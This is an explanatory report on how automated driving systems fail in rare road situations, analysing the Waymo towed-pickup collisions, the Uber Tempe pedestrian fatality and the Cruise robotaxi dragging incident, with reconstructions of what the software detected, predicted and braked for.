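# Unusual road situations as a test of commonsense in automated driving

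## What the long tail is and how a self-driving car decides

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving in place of a human. Its most visible use is the robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. These cars handle ordinary traffic well, but some of their best-documented failures happened in situations that most drivers would understand even though few ever encounter them.

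One such scene took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, and part of it stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A person approaching from behind can see at a glance that the pickup will follow the tow truck and stay partly in the lane as long as the two are coupled. A Waymo car approaching in that lane struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying a rider, and no one was injured.

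The details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the software wrongly predicting where the pickup would go next. The pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo did not describe the path that the software predicted. A fair guess is that it treated the pickup as a vehicle under its own power, which would soon have left the lane or straightened up.

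### Why rare events add up

The towed pickup belongs to the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph that ranks every kind of situation by how often it occurs. A few tall bars on the left represent common situations, such as following a car or stopping at a red light, and a long row of low bars to their right represents the rare ones. Davis and Marcus described the same pattern in language in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The phrase "of the year" is very common, while "moldy blueberry soda" is almost never written, though readers understand it easily. They blamed the long tail for a familiar pattern in AI research, in which a system quickly becomes mediocre, because the common cases are few, and then improves more and more slowly.

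A large fleet meets rare events far more often than a single driver does. Suppose that a pickup towed askew turns up once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and has about a 6% chance of ever meeting one. Waymo's cars add about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the fleet would meet five a quarter on average. Now suppose that there are 1,000 such kinds of event, all equally rare. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles, so the fleet would meet 5,000 a quarter, or about 55 a day. The human driver would meet one every ten months or so, nearly always of a kind new to that driver, and would usually cope. Only the fleet's mileage is real in this example, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes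 one-in-a-million events as weekly occurrences.

Researchers who build test sets need a more precise definition of the long tail, and the definition they choose affects which situations count. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) selects scenarios partly by frequency. Under its frequency rule, a scenario type is long-tail if it falls outside the most common types that together make up 80% of an older collection of drives. Night driving therefore counts, because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, and so does changing lanes. A stricter search of Waymo's driving data for *WOD-E2E* (2025) kept only 0.03% of it. A situation can be rare in a dataset without being strange on the road, and this report is concerned with failures in strange situations.

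### From sensors to steering

The steps from a scene to a movement of the steering wheel are easiest to follow in a modular automated driving system (ADS), which splits the work among separate components. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, analyzed a modular test system that Uber ran in 2018 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

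The car gathered its information mainly from one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, and many thousands of such measurements give the shape and position of the objects around the car. Radar does the same with radio waves. It measures speed well and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Cameras supply details the other two lack, such as the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, but raindrops, road grime and ice can spoil the view, as Waymo (2026) acknowledges of its current sensors. The lidar on Uber's car had a range of just over 100 metres. At 45 mph, the test programme's top speed, a car covers that distance in five seconds, so it must do all the remaining work within that time.

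Detection software first picks out objects in the sensor data, and classification software then assigns each one to a category. Uber's system had categories for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for anything it could not identify. Tracking software then connects an object's successive positions to work out its heading and speed.

The car then predicts where each object will go. Uber's software gave most objects a goal based on their category and combined it with their recent movement to generate several possible paths. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the "other" category got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Predicting paths by category relies on everyday assumptions about traffic, including how vehicles usually move. The Phoenix collisions began at this step, because a pickup on a tow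 hook moves differently.

The planner compares the predicted paths with the car's intended path and changes speed or direction if they cross. The control system turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

A detailed map supports every stage. Uber's staff made theirs by driving each route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals and buildings. On later trips, the software compared sensor readings with the map to find the car's exact position. Waymo also locates its cars this way, since a GPS signal can fade. The company calls the map a "prior", meaning an expectation to compare with what the sensors show. Having the map frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The map helps least with an unusual scene, because it records the street as it normally is.

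The weakness of such a chain is that each component depends on the output of the one before. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early error grows as it passes through later components, and how hand-written rules fail in complex or rare situations. The main alternative is a single network that learns to go from sensor input to planned path, usually by imitating human drivers, so nobody has to define a towed pickup for it. But engineers can rarely tell why such a network chose a path, and Hu and colleagues find it fragile in situations that its training data barely covered.

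Waymo now uses a design between these two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained as a whole, that still produces explicit objects and road layouts. A separate layer can therefore check each proposed path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models still make things up. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, because a shortcut would let newer rivals catch up. Another design, the vision-language-action model, builds on a network pretrained on images and text. It outputs a planned path, often preceded by a reasoning trace, which is a written account of the scene and the intended manoeuvre.

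### Commonsense, physical and social

Text and images from outside driving are attractive because they may contain the common sense that the Phoenix cars lacked. Marcus and Davis, in *AI's hardest problem?*, define common sense as "the sort of basic knowledge that we expect ordinary people to possess". An example in their earlier survey shows why a list of facts would not be enough. If a robot waiter fetches a glass for a guest's wine and finds a dead cockroach at the bottom, it should not pour the wine. Hardly any text mentions this case, but the robot does not need to have stored it if it can work out the answer from more general knowledge. Common sense on the road is likewise everyday knowledge of how objects, people and institutions behave, used to judge unfamiliar situations. One general fact, that a towed thing follows whatever tows it, covers pickups, trailers, boats and broken-down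 buses at any angle.

Davis and Marcus count naive physics and naive psychology, the untaught understanding of objects and of minds, among the basic domains of human reasoning. Understanding road scenes requires both. Naive physics includes knowing that a sheet of water hides how deep it is, that a heavy load takes longer to stop, and that something that went under the front bumper and has not come out is still under the car.

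The social part concerns what people and institutions mean. Police tape across a street would not slow a car down, but drivers stop at it anyway. An officer's hand signal overrides a green light. A stopped school bus with flashing red lights means that children may be about to cross. Better sensors help little here, because even a perfect measurement of the tape does not reveal that driving through it is prohibited.

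Many scenes need both kinds of judgement. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the other lanes are clear. There is room to pass, but a sensible driver takes another route or turns round. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to supply that kind of judgement.

It is disputed whether such models have any commonsense at all. Marcus and Davis argued in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that engineers can fix any single blunder, but new ones keep appearing because nobody has found a general solution. They tested models from 2024, which newer ones far surpass. Driving adds further difficulties. Waymo reports that its vision-language models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial understanding. They therefore send hints to a faster system that does the driving. Their knowledge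 helps only if it reaches the planner in time and the planner acts on it.

### Five steps at which a response can fail

To find out what a car lacked, we first need to know where its response failed. The stages of the modular system can be grouped into four steps, and a fifth covers what happens after something has gone wrong or the car has stopped.

| Step | What has to go right | In the Phoenix scene |
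|---|---|---|
| Detect | Register that something is there, and where | A large object is partly in the lane ahead |
| Identify | Establish what it is and what part it plays | It is a pickup on tow, with nobody driving it |
| Predict | Estimate what it will do next | It will follow the tow truck and stay half in the lane |
| Decide | Choose a path and a speed | Hang back or change lanes |
| Recover | Limit the harm after an error, or get moving again safely | Keep the next car from repeating the collision |

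Waymo's explanation places the Phoenix collisions at the predict step. That step is hard to separate from the identify step here, because "vehicle" is a correct label for the pickup but omits the property that mattered, which is that it was being towed. Recovery also failed at the fleet level, since a second car made the same mistake minutes after the first collision. Each of the failures from 2018 to 2026 involves at least one of these steps, and some involve several.

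Recovery usually begins with a stop. The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an ADS seeks when it cannot or should not continue, such as being parked at the kerb. It is less clear whether stopping in a live traffic lane qualifies. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to distinguish the best stop a given ADS can manage from the stop one should expect of a sound ADS in the same car on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, and stopping in the lane is acceptable. If a collision with a deer disables the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, but it is still a failure, because the car could have reached the shoulder. Without that distinction, the standard is circular, because any system that managed to stop at all would meet it.

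A stopped or hesitating car can also request remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to its requests for information or suggest a path, without steering it continuously. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, treats requests for such help as a response to circumstances the system cannot handle. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant may give the car information or a new goal, but anyone who brakes or steers it remotely in real time is legally a remote driver.

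Companies can also avoid some difficult situations by restricting where and when the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is approved to drive. Uber confined its 2018 tests in the Phoenix area to routes it had already mapped, with no highways and no heavy rain or snow, though it allowed driving at night. Such limits work for conditions that a company can foresee or observe in time, but they do little about a tow truck that turns up on an approved road in good weather.

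A software recall is a safety defect notice filed with NHTSA and usually remedied by updating the fleet's software, without taking the cars to a garage. IoT World Today's *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall* identifies the Phoenix recall, which covered 444 vehicles, as Waymo's first. Waymo began installing the new software nine days after the collisions and finished updating all the affected cars on January 12, 2024, before filing the notice on February 16.

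Such an update fixes one known fault but doesn't show what would have prevented it. More driving data might have helped if it had included enough oddly towed vehicles, but by February 2024 Waymo's cars had covered only a little over 10 million miles without a driver. General knowledge of towing might have prevented the fault without any examples, provided the car could use that knowledge in its prediction in time. Perhaps neither was necessary, because a planner that kept well clear of any large object moving oddly near its lane could have avoided the pickup without understanding why it moved that way. Every failure from Tempe in 2018 onwards raises the same question of whether preventing it required more data, more knowledge of the world, or neither.

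## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking from the median across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was more than 100 metres away. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's test software approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes her death as the first involving an autonomous test vehicle.

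The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and nothing stood between Herzberg and the car. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car up the street and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. In footage from the car's dashboard camera, Herzberg comes into view only about two seconds before the impact, but the footage is misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than it appears in the footage.

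### What the car recorded

The car's radar detected Herzberg early, 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system kept tracking her until the car hit her. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software labelled her and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
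| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

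The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Under its rules, it predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in its lane, the car planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed from 44 to 39 mph mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

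### Three design choices

The mislabelling was so damaging because each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had previously found it. A single position gives no direction or speed, so Herzberg appeared to stand still after each change. If the label then held for a moment, the software had only a fraction of a second of movement to work with, and it predicted a path along the lane based on the goal attached to the label. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 also acted as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

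The road's dimensions show roughly how much information the software discarded. Herzberg entered the 4.1-metre-wide left lane about 3.9 seconds before the impact and was partly in the right lane at 1.5 seconds, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk and apparently steady pace. The sensors had already followed her for 1.7 seconds when she entered the left lane. Extending her path at the same speed would have put her in front of the car at about the moment it arrived, however the software classified her.

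Another design choice affected people crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report describes a narrower limit, in which the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing. It might still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them pedestrians. Since it never gave Herzberg that label, the missing goal probably mattered less in this crash than the discarded history. The report is not entirely clear on this, because it also cites the lack of a crosswalk to explain why the system never classified her correctly.

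The last choice was about braking. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software started what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed gently, without using its maximum permitted braking to soften the impact.

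Uber said it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Sudden stops can be dangerous, and another vehicle had rear-ended an Uber car in 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The NTSB does not say whether hard braking caused any of them. The system was also designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, so it responded least to the most urgent hazards. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable for an experimental system, but it objected to combining the pause with this limit on braking.

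### When the car could still have stopped

The two braking limits make it possible to estimate when it became too late to stop. At 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and it would then stay at that level until the car stopped. For a car travelling at v metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is

(1.4v − 2.3) + (v − 4.9)² / 14

The first bracket is the distance the car covers while braking builds up. The car loses 4.9 m/s during that time, and the second term is the distance it needs to lose the rest of its speed at full braking. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s). It would have needed about 42 metres to stop, 25.6 while the braking built up and 16.2 at full braking.

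| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed | Result of braking at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | 107 m | 41 m | Stops with 65 m to spare |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | 50 m | 42 m | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | 22 m | 40 m | Hits her at about 35 mph |

The distance left at 5.6 seconds is the NTSB's figure. The other two are sums of the distances the car covered at its recorded speeds.

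On this estimate, the last chance to stop came about 2.2 seconds before the impact. Herzberg was then still in the next lane, about 0.7 seconds from entering the car's lane. To stop in time under Uber's limits, the car had to predict that she would cross its path, but the software kept discarding the record of her earlier positions that it needed for that prediction.

Even 1.2 seconds before impact, harder braking would have made a large difference. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If it had reached that level instantly, it would have stopped in 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. Brakes take time to respond, however, and with a delay of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit her at about 14 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same 7 m/s² cap, braking at 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed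 to about 23 mph and the energy to little more than a third of that in the actual collision.

These figures assume that braking starts immediately, on a level road, from a steady speed, although the car was already slowing for its turn. A delay of 0.4 seconds would use up the whole margin at 2.6 seconds before impact. The figures also treat Herzberg as standing still at the point of impact, but she was walking, so a car that slowed without stopping might have missed her. Braking to a full stop was physically possible at 5.6 seconds, but the car then had only a single radar reading of something in a turn lane. A more realistic opportunity came at 3.9 seconds, when the car had been tracking her for 1.7 seconds and was still 74 metres away.

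### The disabled brakes, the operator and the company

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever the test software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test whether the Volvo would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in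 the dark. But a physical test supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, moved a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a standard XC90 under similar conditions. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

With the Volvo's system off, safety depended on Vasquez. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence.

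The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. If anything, this understates the time available, because it subtracts the time needed to stop from the time to impact at full speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Based on stopping distance, the car could still have stopped if full braking had started little more than a second before the impact.

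The NTSB and Vasquez's lawyers disagree about what she was looking at, but both accounts have her eyes off the road. Her streaming account played a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR, her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another phone on her knee. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that she claimed she had been told to monitor the company's Slack channel continuously, whereas Uber said she was to do so only when not driving. She also believed that automatic braking was active.

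Supervising a machine that rarely fails is well known to cause this kind of inattention, which researchers call automation complacency. It tends to get worse as the machine gets more reliable. Uber had made it more likely about five months before the crash by moving from two people in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's beforehand. When managers did look at recordings between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department and no manager working solely on safety.

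*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) traces the failures of such systems to organisations as well as technology. According to the summary of this analysis in *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), Uber's staff were under pressure to deliver a working product and relied too heavily on operators staying alert for long periods.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the list omits the driving system. The NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will have faults, so safety depends on the protections around it. That is a sensible way to judge a test programme,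 but it understates the software's importance. It is reasonable to require that a system can follow a moving object across a road before it is tested at 45 mph.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that such a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan et al. regard the settlement as a missed opportunity, because no court decided whether Uber was liable for disabling the Volvo's braking or for its weak risk analysis.

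### Missing common sense or poor engineering

The crash can be described as a failure of common sense. People cross roads where it suits them, and the median on this stretch had a brick path that looked like a walkway. It also had four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, which suggests that people did cross there. Most drivers also know that someone pushing a bicycle moves at walking pace and can go in any direction. An even more basic piece of knowledge, part of naive physics, is that an object still has a past after an observer changes their mind about what it is.

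Some researchers propose adding such knowledge as a separate layer of software. Gilpin (2020) designed a system that looks for conflicts between a car's components, reconciles them and explains its conclusion. Such a check might have caught an object whose classification kept switching between vehicle and unknown. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies hand-written commonsense rules to the output of vision networks in a driving simulator. For example, if several cars ahead change lanes at the same spot, the program infers an obstacle that the network missed.

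Kimbrell and colleagues blame over-reliance on machine learning for the lack of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Tempe is a poor example of that problem. Their obstacle rule works only if at least two other vehicles react to the hazard, and the NTSB describes none that reacted to Herzberg. More importantly, a wrong label led to a fatal collision because engineers had deliberately designed the system to discard an object's tracking history when its label changed and to suspend braking in an emergency.

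IEEE Spectrum describes "a cascade of poor design decisions". Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* calls the crash a basic failure, since stopping for a pedestrian in front of the car was close to a solved problem. Uber's staff had the common sense to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but nobody had built that expectation into the software. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for this, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests.

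Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each run covered the full 11.2-mile loop, so a shortage of driving there was not the problem either. More examples of people pushing bicycles at night might have made the labels steadier, but the rule that discarded the tracking history would have stayed in place until someone noticed its effects and rewrote it. Ryan et al. mention Macrae's related finding that Uber was slow to learn from its test drives because it had too much information to review.

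Uber changed its software after the crash. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road anywhere. It no longer suspended braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority.

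Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted she would cross, and started braking in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew in detail. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version included other changes, so the result does not show which mattered most. Uber said false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It remained unknown how often the new rules would have caused needless hard braking at 45 mph.

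The evidence favours the engineering explanation. A lack of common sense may help explain why the software failed to identify a woman with a bicycle, who together did not fit any one category. But some wrong labels are inevitable, and a sound system has to cope with them. Keeping the tracking history would have helped with any mislabelled object that moved steadily, including a deer or a wheelchair user, and would have required no knowledge of deer or wheelchairs. But giving pedestrians a goal of crossing anywhere helps only if the software recognises them as pedestrians. The Volvo's factory system could probably have prevented the death without any understanding of why people cross where they do.

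That conclusion depends on how Herzberg was moving. She was already walking steadily across the road, so her past positions showed where she was going. If she had been waiting on the median for a gap in traffic, her past positions would have shown only that she was standing still, and a driver would have had to judge from the place, the bicycle and the direction of her gaze whether she was about to step out.

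## San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian trapped under a robotaxi

A pedestrian's past movement gave much less warning in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, because another car threw her into the robotaxi's path. At 9:29 p.m. two cars set off from the same red light and crossed Market Street side by side. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was on the left, and an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was on the right. Meanwhile, a woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

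The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Almost at once it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered serious injuries.

Most of the technical detail comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Both relied heavily on material from Cruise. Smith adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the redactions in its report hide even the number of cameras on the car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*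 and judged the car much more harshly on the same evidence.

### Two paths that crossed

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for half a minute before she stepped into the road, and it had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Exponent measures time in seconds before the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
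| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 | The robotaxi's software drops her track | 17.6 mph |
| 1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

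When the pedestrian stepped out, the software predicted that she would clear the robotaxi's lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating. That prediction was correct. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software was also predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own planned path, found no conflict, and did not check whether the two might hit each other.

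A computer can easily check road users' predicted paths against each other. With 30 road users in view, the software has to compare 30 predicted paths with the car's own, and comparing every pair adds another 435 comparisons. Deciding how to respond to the results is harder. Predicted paths cross all the time in a city, and usually somebody brakes or steps aside. A car that braked hard for every possible collision nearby would produce the false alarms that Uber had feared. It could respond more mildly by not speeding up while someone is standing in front of an approaching car in the next lane.

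The Nissan's collision was a much clearer warning, and one of the robotaxi's cameras captured it. But the software tracked the woman only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because something was occupying the road ahead. That fallback was sound, but it came so late that it slowed the car by only half a mile per hour.

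### How much time there was to brake

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if the software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) away. She landed at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. It took 0.53 seconds to react, and in that time the car covered about two thirds of the distance.

The robotaxi would have had far more room to stop if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Its recorded speeds indicate that it was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her, and it needed only about 6.5 metres to stop. The software had about 2.1 seconds to react (2.9 seconds minus 0.78). These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi's collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's, and harder still with a statement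 by Cruise that its car "unavoidably struck her".

A human driver would have had much less time to spare. Exponent allowed 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Those times add up to at least 3.1 seconds, and the robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, the sum is slightly too pessimistic. Exponent calculated that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would still have avoided her, so a driver who reacted in two seconds would just have missed her, but most drivers in Exponent's range would have hit her. Some might not even have noticed the Nissan's collision, because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

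Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the robotaxi accelerates towards a woman in a crosswalk, Exponent treats it as a superior machine that can rely on its prediction that she will be out of its way in time. When the robotaxi then fails to brake for her, Exponent compares it with a human, who could not have reacted fast enough either. But a careful human would have been less sure of the prediction and might have driven more slowly from the start.

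The robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman spent in its lane. If it had stayed at or below 10 mph, it would still have been nearly 20 metres away when she landed. Koopman suggests that the acceleration may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. A violation is less certain because the law allows actions other than slowing down, and she had left the lane well before the car arrived.

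In slides, Koopman (2024) proposed a simpler test, asking whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. A good overall safety record does not excuse negligent driving, just as it does not excuse a normally safe driver who runs a red light. Koopman wrote that, by this test, the robotaxi should arguably have been more cautious.

### How far-fetched the scenario was

Cruise's staff thought nobody could reasonably expect the car to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the woman and flip her into the robotaxi's lane. Koopman quotes staff calling such expectations "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

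They were right that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence, in which a woman flew over a car. But a driver can still see that someone stuck on foot between moving cars is in danger and may do something sudden. Koopman gives a simpler scenario, in which the woman notices the Nissan coming and runs back across the robotaxi's lane.

How rare the situation is depends on how narrowly it is described. Hit-and-run drivers very seldom throw a pedestrian in front of a second car, but pedestrians often get stuck halfway across a busy street. A planner that slowed down for stranded pedestrians would have been better prepared for this crash.

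### Twenty feet

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after the bumper hit her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact and stayed still for about a twentieth of a second.

After a collision, Cruise's software could choose an emergency stop, which kept the car in place, or a pullover to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and with which side. The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. It had also lost the label "pedestrian", but Exponent found that this made no difference at this stage, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. In Tempe, by contrast, each change of label erased the tracking history.

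To work out which side of the car had been in the collision, the software looked at where its tracker had placed objects just before the impact. The tracker used lidar, and the car's body blocks the lidars' view of the area right next to it. The lidars detected only one of the woman's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. Treating side impacts differently is reasonable in itself, since a person hit by the side of a car is less likely to be under it.

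Even a side impact would not have required the robotaxi to move. It was already in the outermost traffic lane, with a bike lane behind flexible posts to its right, so it met the location requirement for the pullover. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot. Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman replies that mapping errors are inevitable and that a safe system has to handle them.

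The second movement lasted about seven seconds, and the car reached 7.7 mph. Throughout, a wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. About two seconds into the movement, the traction control system detected resistance to the car's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other wheels that the software diagnosed a fault and ordered a stop. The car stopped after another three seconds, with a rear wheel on the woman's leg, as Koopman notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

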